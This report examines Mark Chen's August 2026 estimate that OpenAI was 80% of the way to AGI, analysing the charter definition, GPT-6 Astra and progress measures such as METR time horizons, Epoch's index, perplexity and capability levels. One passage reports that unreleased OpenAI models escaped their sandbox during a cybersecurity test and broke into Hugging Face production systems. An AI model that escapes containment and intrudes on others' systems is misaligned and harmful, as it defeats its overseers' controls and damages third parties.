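# Mark Chen's August 2026 estimate that OpenAI was 80% of the way to AGI

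## What Chen said, and the definition of AGI behind it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do intellectual work in general at least as well as people can, whereas earlier systems each did one narrow job. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, considers building AGI its central purpose. In August 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, estimated that the company was about 80% of the way there.

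The estimate appeared in Alex Heath's *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (2026), a long report based on interviews with OpenAI's leaders, which TIME magazine published on 26 August. Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026), an issue of a newsletter that digests online discussion of AI, then passed on a summary of the TIME report that had Chen "estimating progress at roughly 80%". Those are a summariser's words, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact wording. "Progress at roughly 80%" also differs slightly from "80% of the way". Someone who has finished eight of the ten items on a plan has made 80% progress on the plan, however much work the last two require.

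Chen is well placed to judge at least part of the question. Rene Haas, chief executive of the chip designer Arm, interviewed him for the company's podcast and introduced him as OpenAI's former head of frontiers research, which covered reasoning and multimodal models (models that handle images as well as text). Chen led the teams that built the image generator DALL-E and the coding model Codex and added vision to GPT-4. As chief research officer, he sees models and test results before customers do, while most outsiders in late August 2026 had to judge OpenAI by the products it had already shipped.

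Chen can see what OpenAI's unreleased models do, which makes him a better judge of where the company stands than of how far it has to go. The remaining distance also depends on what counts as AGI and on how hard the unsolved problems prove to be, and a research director can only extrapolate about that difficulty, like everyone else. In Latent Space's *How close is AGI?*, a clip from an interview, he said that models are getting steadily closer to producing more of the new ideas themselves. That remark includes no number and is as consistent with an estimate of 50% as with one of 80%.

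Chen also has an interest in the answer. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026), OpenAI was preparing for a possible public offering by 2027 and reportedly planned to spend about $750 billion on computing through 2030, while its annualised revenue was roughly $40 billion, compared with more than $65 billion for its rival Anthropic. Some Reddit users whose comments Latent Space collected thought the talk of AGI suspiciously convenient for a company about to sell shares. They were criticising Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but the same suspicion applies to Chen. It is a reason to discount his figure somewhat, but it gives little reason to think he picked 80% for effect, because Altman made a stronger claim in the same report.

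Altman told TIME that he expected OpenAI to have, by the end of 2026, an internal system that the company would call AGI. Because the system would be internal and OpenAI would apply the label itself, the forecast could come true without any public release.

### The charter definition

How bold the 80% estimate is depends on what Chen counts as AGI. This report assumes he meant the definition in OpenAI's charter, its 2018 statement of principles, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That seems a fair assumption, since Chen is an officer of the company and was talking about its goal. According to eWeek, TIME also gave this definition.

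The definition sets three conditions, and a system has to meet all of them.

A *highly autonomous* system completes a job without supervision. If a model drafts an excellent legal brief, but a lawyer has to supply the facts, catch the errors and decide when the brief is ready to file, the model has done only one step of the lawyer's work, though perhaps the longest. Autonomy in the charter's sense would mean that the system splits a goal into steps, detects when a step has gone wrong, recovers, and stops at the right point. The charter doesn't quantify "highly". A system that runs unattended for an afternoon and one that runs unattended for a year are both autonomous to some degree, and OpenAI has left itself room to decide how much autonomy is enough.

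To *outperform humans* is to do better than they do, so a system that only matches them does not qualify. The charter doesn't specify which humans. Nearly any competent tax program beats the average adult at tax returns, but beating the average accountant is harder, and beating the best accountant in the country is much harder again. Since the charter is about work, the sensible comparison is with people who do the job for a living. The charter also doesn't define performance. Many employers would prefer a system whose work is slightly worse than a professional's at a hundredth of the cost, and whether that system "outperforms" the professional depends on whether price counts as part of performance.

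*Most economically valuable work* is the condition that makes the intelligence general. "Most" means more than half, so a system could be hopeless at many jobs and still be AGI under the charter. The difficulty is deciding how to measure work. Imagine an economy of ten people, with six clerks who earn $30,000 a year each and four surgeons who earn $300,000 each. A system that outperforms all the clerks and none of the surgeons would meet the condition if work is measured by jobs, since it outperforms people in 60% of them. It would fall far short if work is measured by wages, because the clerks earn only $180,000 of the total $1,380,000, or 13%. The bar is also much lower if only work at a computer counts. If nursing, building and cooking count too, software without a capable robot body cannot do a large part of the economy's work.

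A chess program plays without supervision and beats every human, but it fails the "most" condition because it only plays chess. A chatbot that gives useful help in nearly every occupation may fail on autonomy. Strong evidence on one condition therefore doesn't make up for a gap in another. The charter's definition is also all or nothing, so saying that a company is 80% of the way to AGI requires a measure of partial progress that the charter doesn't contain.

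OpenAI's people have not kept to the charter's wording either. The Next Web (2026) gives OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans, in a report on comments that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made in early September. This looser definition mentions neither autonomy nor work. A model might be smarter than most people on almost any test, yet an employer might still be unable to let it handle a client's accounts unsupervised. Altman used another standard when he told TIME that he expected the company's next model to be the first that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing". That may be true, but most paid work involves little invention, and a system could make real discoveries in mathematics while falling well short of the charter's definition.

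Reddit users in Latent Space's digest asked which benchmark or threshold OpenAI was using, and pointed out that without one nobody could show the year-end forecast to be wrong. Their complaint was about Altman, but it applies at least as strongly to Chen's figure, which doesn't even have a date. OpenAI has a benchmark for economically valuable work, GDPval, but the launch materials for its next model, released in September, gave no GDPval score. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* found the omission odd, given the charter.

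### Astra in August 2026

That next model was Astra, and it explains much of the confidence in the TIME interviews. It was still unreleased on 26 August, when IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Secretive Astra AI Can Work for Days and Invent New Knowledge* (2026) reported that it could work for days at a time and operate computers at a speed that insiders called superhuman. Astra had also reportedly met OpenAI's internal benchmark for an "automated research intern", the company's name for a system that carries out bounded research tasks under human direction.

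Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had aimed to have the intern by September 2026, and by late August he was saying that Astra was it. According to Latent Space, Astra could implement an experiment, run it in OpenAI's own codebase and reproduce work that would take a human researcher about a week. OpenAI's leaders saw this as a research goal met on schedule. It followed a period in which, Altman admitted to TIME, OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be on pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training a model.

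Heath saw some of this himself at a demonstration for customers, where 16 AI agents (copies of a model that can take actions as well as answer questions) worked together on a research-level mathematics problem, and Astra moved rapidly between desktop applications, operating each one. Axios (2026) reports that Altman made his remark about invention at a preview Heath attended.

On their own, the demonstration and the intern benchmark would be weak evidence for a claim about AGI, because OpenAI chose what to demonstrate, set the benchmark and judged whether Astra had passed it. But the model came out soon afterwards, and the results OpenAI published with it were very strong. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar puzzle environments, and 100% on ExploitBench,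 a cybersecurity test. The executives had been describing a real advance. However, these tests measure problem-solving, so they bear far more on the charter's second condition than on its first or third. An intern also works under direction, while the charter requires a system that is highly autonomous. By OpenAI's own description, passing the intern benchmark was therefore a step towards AGI but could not by itself show that OpenAI had reached it.

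OpenAI had also slowed Astra in August because the model's hacking ability had reached the level the company classes as critical, according to The Next Web. The company was being cautious because of a recent cybersecurity test with a large number of agents, in which unreleased OpenAI models escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. eWeek reports that OpenAI then froze or slowed some of its research and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Chen therefore gave his estimate when OpenAI had its strongest model but had stopped part of the work that would lead to the next one.

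On 2 September Altman told Axios that progress on alignment and safety would probably set the company's pace from then on. OpenAI released the model the next day as GPT-6 Astra, eight days after the TIME report. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman called the model a "generational leap" and said people could eventually see it as the arrival of AGI. He also said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI.

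### What the figure came without

Chen's estimate that OpenAI was 80% of the way to AGI depends on a starting point, and the accounts of it don't give one. He might have been counting from OpenAI's founding in 2015, from the first GPT model in 2018, or from a zero at which machines can do nothing. The starting point changes how much is left. A driver who has covered 80% of the route to Edinburgh has about 80 miles left if the trip began in London, about 400 miles away, but only about 40 if it began in York, about 200 miles away.

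The accounts also give no unit for the 80%. Chen could have been thinking of human abilities that OpenAI's models have matched, jobs they can do, the length of task they can finish, or problems crossed off a research plan. He could also have been giving a researcher's overall impression without counting anything, as people often do. An impression from someone in his position is worth having, but nobody can check it or update it as new models arrive.

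It is also unclear which models Chen meant. If he meant the products customers could use in August, Astra had already taken OpenAI past 80% by the time TIME's readers saw the number. If he meant Astra, the public examined the 80% system a little over a week later, while the company's president was calling it AGI. He may also have meant models further from release. Altman told Axios that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon", and a chief research officer would know about those. Chen's job makes it more likely that he meant Astra or its successors than the August products, but the published wording doesn't show which of the two he meant.

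## How a percentage of the way is calculated, and why the scale decides it

Every claim that a project is some percentage of the way to its goal rests on the same calculation, even if the speaker never did it on paper:

p = (x − start) / (endpoint − start)

Here x is the present position, the start is the position that counts as 0%, and the endpoint is the position that counts as 100%. The fraction divides the distance covered so far by the whole distance. A cyclist who started at kilometre 10, has reached kilometre 50 and is heading for kilometre 60 has covered 40 of 50 kilometres, or 80%. Chen gave the percentage, p, but not the present position, the start or the endpoint.

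Changing the units doesn't change the percentage. The cyclist has covered 80% of the distance in miles too, and water that has warmed from 20°C to 60°C on its way to 70°C is also 80% of the way there in Fahrenheit. Equal steps do need to mean the same thing all along the scale. A kilometre is the same length everywhere on the road, but AI progress has no agreed unit like that, so two people can measure the same ability with the same start and endpoint and still report very different percentages.

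### The same model at 80% and at 16%

Suppose progress means the length of the tasks a model can do, measured by how long they take a person. The start is a 1-minute task and the endpoint is a 10,000-minute task, about a month of full-time work.

On a linear scale equal steps are equal additions, and the formula applies to the minutes as they stand. On a logarithmic scale equal steps are equal multiplications, and the formula applies to the logarithms of the minutes:

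p = (log x − log start) / (log endpoint − log start)

In base 10, the logarithm of 1 is 0 and the logarithm of 10,000 is 4. On the logarithmic scale, going from 1 minute to 10 therefore covers a quarter of the way, and going from 10 to 100 covers another quarter. A model that is 80% of the way on this scale is at 3.2, and 10^3.2 is about 1,585 minutes, or 26 hours. On the linear scale, the same model has covered 1,584 of the 9,999 minutes, or 16%. A model that is 80% of the way on the linear scale handles tasks of about 8,000 minutes (133 hours), which is 98% of the way on the logarithmic scale.

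So "80%" can be a fairly modest claim or a very strong one, depending on the scale. The tasks at the endpoint are only 1.25 times as long as the tasks the model already does on the linear scale, but 6.3 times as long on the logarithmic scale. The logarithmic factor also grows with the range. If the scale ran from one minute to a million minutes, the tasks at the endpoint would be 16 times as long as those a model at 80% could do.

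Changing where the scale starts or ends also affects linear and logarithmic scores differently. Moving the endpoint to 100,000 minutes, roughly ten months of work, lowers the 26-hour model's score from 16% to 1.6% on the linear scale, but only from 80% to 64% on the logarithmic one. If the start moves to one second instead, the linear score stays at 16% while the logarithmic score rises to 86%. The closer the start of a logarithmic scale is to zero, the closer every model's score gets to 100%. The scale can't start at zero itself, because zero has no logarithm.

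Neither scale is correct in general. The logarithmic scale makes sense if going from one-hour to ten-hour tasks is thought to be about as hard as going from ten hours to a hundred, and the linear scale makes sense if the aim is to measure how much human labour a model can complete in a single job. An AI researcher would probably use the logarithmic scale, because progress in task length has looked like a straight line on it. That is a guess about Chen, and nothing he said confirms it or rules it out.

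### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of frontier AI models, measures a quantity very close to the one in the example. Its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which is an average on a logarithmic scale. METR then runs the AI model on the same tasks, six times each, inside a harness, the software that gives the model tools and keeps it working in a loop. The last step, which Epoch AI describes in *METR Time Horizons*, is to fit a curve that predicts the chance of success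 from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(b(log t − log h)))

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds four times out of five. That 80% is a success rate and has nothing to do with Chen's.

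The table below places some of METR's results on the scale from 1 to 10,000 minutes. The o3 value comes from the original paper and the GPT-5 value from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current results. The other three appear in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page on the measure. METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, so the older values aren't strictly comparable with the newer ones.

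| Model | 50% time horizon | Logarithmic scale | Linear scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | about 110 minutes | 51% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | about 2 hours 17 minutes | 53% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | about 5.9 hours | 64% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 71% | 7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | at least 75% | at least 10% |

Someone looking at the logarithmic column in the summer of 2026 could easily have estimated "about 80%", which would have seemed ridiculous to someone looking at the linear column.

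A model at 80% on this logarithmic scale needs a horizon of 26 hours, but METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January update, the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but few of the tasks were still beyond the newest models. METR needs failures as well as successes to estimate the task length at which a model's success rate drops to one half. One forecaster, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, declined to take the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 literally, because very long tasks are scarce and their human times are more often guesses than measurements. METR had first put that model at about 14.5 hours, before a correction in March. In June, according to Metavert, METR could not give a robust horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

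The August reports about Astra don't establish its time horizon. The report that it could work for days at a time describes how long the machine runs, whereas a time horizon measures how long the task would take a person, and AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The report that Astra could reproduce about a week of a researcher's work is more relevant. A 40-hour week is 2,400 minutes, which is 85% of the way on the logarithmic scale and 24% on the linear one. But completing one week-long task doesn't show how often the model fails at others of that length.

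A separate group of researchers did estimate a horizon for GPT-6 Astra, in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, but they had the model answer without a chain of thought, the written reasoning it normally produces first. They got a 50% horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes, on a set of tasks that Astra had almost exhausted. Thirty minutes is 37% of the way on the logarithmic scale. Astra's position therefore depends on the test conditions as well as on the choice of endpoints. The result doesn't make Astra a weak model, since nobody uses it without a chain of thought for hard work.

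Task length has a true zero, which a logarithmic scale can't use, but no endpoint, so the 10,000 minutes in the example were an arbitrary choice. On the logarithmic scale, a 16-hour horizon is 75% of the way to a month-long task, 59% of the way to a task that takes a working year, and 45% of the way to one that takes a 40-year career. Perhaps an AGI needs to handle only week-long tasks, because people divide longer projects into pieces anyway. Or it may need to run a project for years, as a chief engineer does. The charter's phrase "highly autonomous" could mean either.

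If the trend were levelling off, the data could be used to estimate an endpoint. METR considered fitting a curve with a ceiling but rejected it because the growth showed no sign of slowing. Without that slowing, tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

Even after someone picks an endpoint, the percentage depends on which tasks are measured. METR's tasks come almost entirely from computing, have clear success criteria and require little background knowledge. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, which is less than an established employee could do. It found that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test. Models are far above human level at some tasks and below it at others that people find easy, and METR expects horizons across all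 economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Each order of magnitude is worth 25 percentage points on the scale in the example, so a model at 80% in software would be at 30% in an occupation where its horizon was a hundred times shorter, about 16 minutes. Anyone using the charter's definition would have to combine the percentages for different occupations, and the time horizon doesn't include a rule for doing so.

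### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A broader index might avoid the dependence on software tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It combines them because once every good model scores close to 100% on a test, the scores no longer show which model is better, and a harder test has no results for the older models.

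The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out in full, comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. Suppose model A took an easy and a medium benchmark, and model B took the medium one and a hard one. The medium benchmark connects them. If B does much better on it than A, then B is more capable, and B's result on the hard benchmark shows how hard that benchmark is. With many models and many overlaps, a statistical fit can estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together. Epoch AI uses this equation:

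expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, or how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Two benchmarks with the same difficulty can have different slopes. ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, a machine-learning test of equal difficulty, has a slope of 0.08, so the same improvement takes about 35 points.

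The equation fixes the differences between models but not how to number them, so Epoch assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 and places everything else relative to them. The arbitrary numbering doesn't affect a percentage, just as the warming water's percentage is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. But the scale has no meaningful start or end to measure a percentage between. An ECI of zero doesn't mean no ability, and no score marks human-level work, let alone AGI. The statistical model does limit capability to a wide range in its raw units, but Epoch chose that range to make the calculation work, without reference to human ability.

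Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, a score of about 154, with a 90% interval from about 152 to 158. Measured from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130, Gemini 3 Pro was already 80% of the way to AGI if the endpoint is 160, but only 40% of the way if it is 190. Both endpoints are invented, and nothing in the index favours one over the other.

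In principle, a panel of professionals could take the benchmarks, and their score could serve as the scale's endpoint. But the ECI describes each test-taker with a single number, which works best when everyone finds the same things hard, and models and people find different things hard. A human panel would probably lose to the models on graduate-level science questions and beat them on tasks that have little to do with any benchmark. The endpoint would therefore measure human performance on 41 benchmarks, which is not the charter's standard.

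A ten-point gain on the ECI multiplies a model's odds of success on ARC-AGI by about eight and its odds on WeirdML by a little more than two. In this respect the ECI resembles a logarithmic scale, and a ten-point gain does not represent a fixed amount of additional work that AI can do. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes curves to convert it into expected benchmark scores.

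The strongest models are also hard to place on the index, because Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its adjusted scores lie between 10% and 90%. The near-perfect results that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath's hardest tier, ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench couldn't count towards those four. Harder tests would solve this for a while, but they would extend the scale upwards without bringing an endpoint any closer.

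### Perplexity

OpenAI has tracked another measure for years and kept it to itself until November 2026. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that did come next:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(token i | all earlier tokens)

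perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

N is the number of tokens in the test text, Σ means the sum over all of them, and ln is the natural logarithm. If a model always gives the right token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, the same as for a choice between two equally likely options. Lower is better for both measures, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0. Researchers also call log-perplexity the loss, or the pretraining loss when they measure it straight after pretraining.

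OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that this number is the key to understanding progress in AI, because most techniques only harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. He wanted AI companies to compare models by it and to agree on limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a sufficient milestone was a replacement for today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. Stanciuc noted in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026) that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

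Pachocki published log-perplexity figures for OpenAI's own models, measured on internal code that the company had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expected further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68, but said he did not know what they would be.

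Unlike task length and the ECI, perplexity has a natural floor and a natural starting point. A log-perplexity of 0 is perfect prediction, while a model that knew nothing would spread its guesses evenly over its vocabulary, which gives about 11.5 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. With these endpoints, the formula puts GPT-3.5 at 91% of the way in 2022 and the model that was breaking new ground in mathematics at 93%. These percentages clearly don't measure the distance to AGI, because most of the fall from 11.5 comes from spelling, grammar and other regularities that models learned long ago. The floor of zero is also unreachable, because real text contains choices that no reader could predict, such as the name a programmer gives to a variable. Nobody knows how much of the remaining loss comes from such choices.

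More sensible ends produce a more interesting number. If GPT-3.5's 0.99 is the start and Pachocki's 0.70 the endpoint, a model at 0.76 has covered 0.23 of 0.29, or 79%. With 0.68 as the endpoint it has covered 74%. (Using perplexity in place of its logarithm turns the 79% into 82%. The choice between linear and logarithmic matters much less when the range is narrow.)

Chen could have known these numbers in August, since OpenAI has tracked the score privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). But the match with his 80% is weak evidence that he used them. Pachocki never called 0.70 AGI, and an endpoint of 0.60 would be just as easy to defend and would turn the 79% into 59%. With this much freedom in choosing the ends of the scale, it is almost inevitable that some combination gives about 80%.

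Calculating a percentage of the way requires a start and an endpoint. Pachocki needs neither for his own purpose, because a speed limit only requires that everyone can tell whether a driver is above or below it.

#### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

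For Chen's 80%, the most important of them is that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of Kaplan's figures, which pair the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. The third column below is the percentage of the way from 0.99 to 0.70.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Way from 0.99 to 0.70 | Anthropic's index |
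|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 30% | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 30% | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 30% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 39% | 137 |

o3 is far ahead of GPT-4o by capability but no further along by loss. Lorica, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), attributes much of the capability gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four models but ranks third in capability. Anthropic built its index using Epoch's method but with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and the reference note *Epoch AI* cautions that the scores aren't directly comparable with the public ECI. This doesn't weaken Kaplan's point, which depends only on comparisons within his own index.

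Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. On the scale from 0.99 to 0.70, OpenAI therefore stayed at around 30% for nearly three years, while its models went from writing passable essays to doing hours of professional programming. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did before. Any percentage based on loss would have badly understated progress in 2024 and 2025, and may exaggerate the change in 2026.

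In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress perplexity fails to capture in open-weight reasoning models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, the ECI still rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. Someone who tracked only perplexity would therefore miss roughly half of the progress. Ivanov wasn't sure that the result carries over to closed models like OpenAI's, but it fits Kaplan's examples well.

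Kaplan's second drawback is that companies can shift the number by changing the training mix or the test format. Davidmanheim pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that the score also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of 1/16. One splits the word into two tokens, with a probability of 1/4 each, and has a perplexity of 4. The other splits it into four tokens, with a probability of 1/2 each, and has a perplexity of 2. The second model's lower perplexity makes it look much better, though both predict the word equally well. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, and each company tests on its own code, so Kaplan compared only the slopes of the two curves, not their levels. Mowshowitz mentions a worry that even OpenAI's own figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4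 and GPT-4o.

Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pretraining loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. He would prefer to pace development by several measures together, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. That is probably safer, but it makes a single percentage harder to define, because somebody would have to decide how much each measure counts.

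### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI once had a scale with both a beginning and an end. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that the company had shown its staff five levels for tracking progress towards AGI. Level 1 is chatbots, which can hold a conversation. Level 2 is reasoners, which solve problems about as well as educated people. Level 3 is agents, which can act on a user's behalf. Level 4 is innovators, which can help with invention. Level 5 is organisations, AI that can do the work of an entire organisation.

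Level 4 out of five would be 80%, and Altman's remark to TIME that the next model would be the first to invent things that matter sounds a lot like level 4. If Chen's figure has a simple source, this is a plausible one. However, no account of the interview mentions the levels, and the arithmetic wouldn't be sound even if he had used them.

The levels rank agents above reasoners but don't define how far above, and the numbers 1 to 5 only label the order. OpenAI could have numbered the same levels 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50, and a company at the fourth level would then be 10 / 50, or 20%, of the way. Even with the original numbers, the percentage depends on the starting point. Counting from an imaginary level 0 gives 80%, but counting from level 1, where OpenAI placed itself in 2024, gives (4 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 75%.

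The Mohs scale ranks minerals by which one scratches which, with topaz at 8 and diamond at 10. Direct measurements show that diamond is several times harder than topaz, but the scale doesn't reflect this because Friedrich Mohs numbered the minerals in order without measuring the gaps between them. A mineral at 8 out of 10 is therefore not necessarily 80% as hard as diamond. Likewise, the gap between helping with an invention and running an organisation could be larger than all the earlier gaps together. It could also be small, if an organisation is mostly a large number of well-coordinated agents.

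Counting levels to get a percentage would be valid if each level stood for an equal share of something, as the items do in a score built from a list of abilities or in a share of the economy's tasks. OpenAI's levels aren't defined that way. Still, TIME's readers would have learned more from "level 4 of 5" than from "80%", because they could have looked up what level 4 means and argued about whether Astra had reached it.

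## Counting human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists human abilities and assigns each a fixed number of points. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated person. A system that can do everything on the list has an AGI Score of 100% and is AGI by the paper's definition. METR's time horizon and Epoch's index have no such endpoint. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The AGI Score would be the obvious published measure for Chen to cite in support of his 80%.

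### The ten domains

The list comes from psychology. When many people take many different tests, those who do well on one test tend to do well on certain others. For example, people with large vocabularies usually do well on general-knowledge quizzes, which suggests that one ability contributes to both. Psychologists find such groups of tests with a statistical method called factor analysis. Over a century of these studies led to Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory beneath it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow the theory to some degree.

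Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, had earlier listed 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes how Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and adapted the rest into ten domains for machines. They gave each domain 10 points, divided among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth 4 points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe) 2 each, and planning and adaptation 1 each.

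The paper describes the tasks and gives examples. Graders then use the best tests available at the time to judge whether a model can do them. No program calculates the score, so two careful graders could disagree by a few points.

| Domain (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
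| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user gave earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
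| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from images and sound, where GPT-4 had scored zero, and another 13 came from reasoning and mathematics.

GPT-5 still scored zero on long-term memory storage. The tasks in this domain test whether a system remembers what it recently learned, such as the ending of a novel draft it read yesterday or a formatting rule the user explained earlier in the week. GPT-5's knowledge was fixed in training, and it started each session with no memory of the last. It could hold a great deal of text within a session, but Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", a strength that hides a weakness elsewhere. Rereading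 everything at each step takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it fails when a task depends on weeks of accumulated context. They say the same about web search, which makes up for a model's unreliable recall of facts without fixing it.

There appears to be no published AGI Score for Astra or any other 2026 model. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the figures from the 2025 paper. GPT-5, which scored 57%, was already a year old when Chen gave his estimate.

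### Ninety per cent with no memory

A system with full marks in nine domains and none in long-term memory storage would score 90%. Suppose 70% of jobs require a worker to remember what happened last week. If nothing could replace that memory, the system could do at most 30% of jobs, even though its score would put it 90% of the way to AGI.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, made this objection to the equal weights soon after the paper appeared, and pointed out that many models actually had zero memory. The weights make a large difference to GPT-5's score. GPT-5 earned 57 of the 90 points outside memory storage, or 63%. If memory storage made up 30% of the total instead of 10%, and the other domains shrank in proportion, it would score 44%. If only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning counted, it would score 90%.

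Some of the weights inside the domains are also hard to defend as a guide to useful work. Planning is worth one point, the same as keeping a musical beat or drawing circles quickly with a mouse.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated the objection. Their paper gives the example of a system that scores 90% with no memory storage, and says that a form of amnesia would severely limit it. They chose equal weights to reward breadth, accept that other weights could be reasonable, and recommend reporting the whole profile alongside the total. That is a sensible reply, but it is also a reason not to quote a single percentage on its own. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) distinguishes the choice of abilities from the choice of weights. Psychologists developed the underlying theory without any AI model in mind, so nobody could have picked the abilities to flatter one. The weights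 were chosen later and at the discretion of the people who set them, who need to disclose that.

A total score describes people better than machines because human abilities tend to go together. An adult who reads well and can do calculus almost certainly remembers yesterday's meeting, so a person's total gives a fair idea of their individual abilities. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for memory storage, a combination that hardly ever occurs in healthy people.

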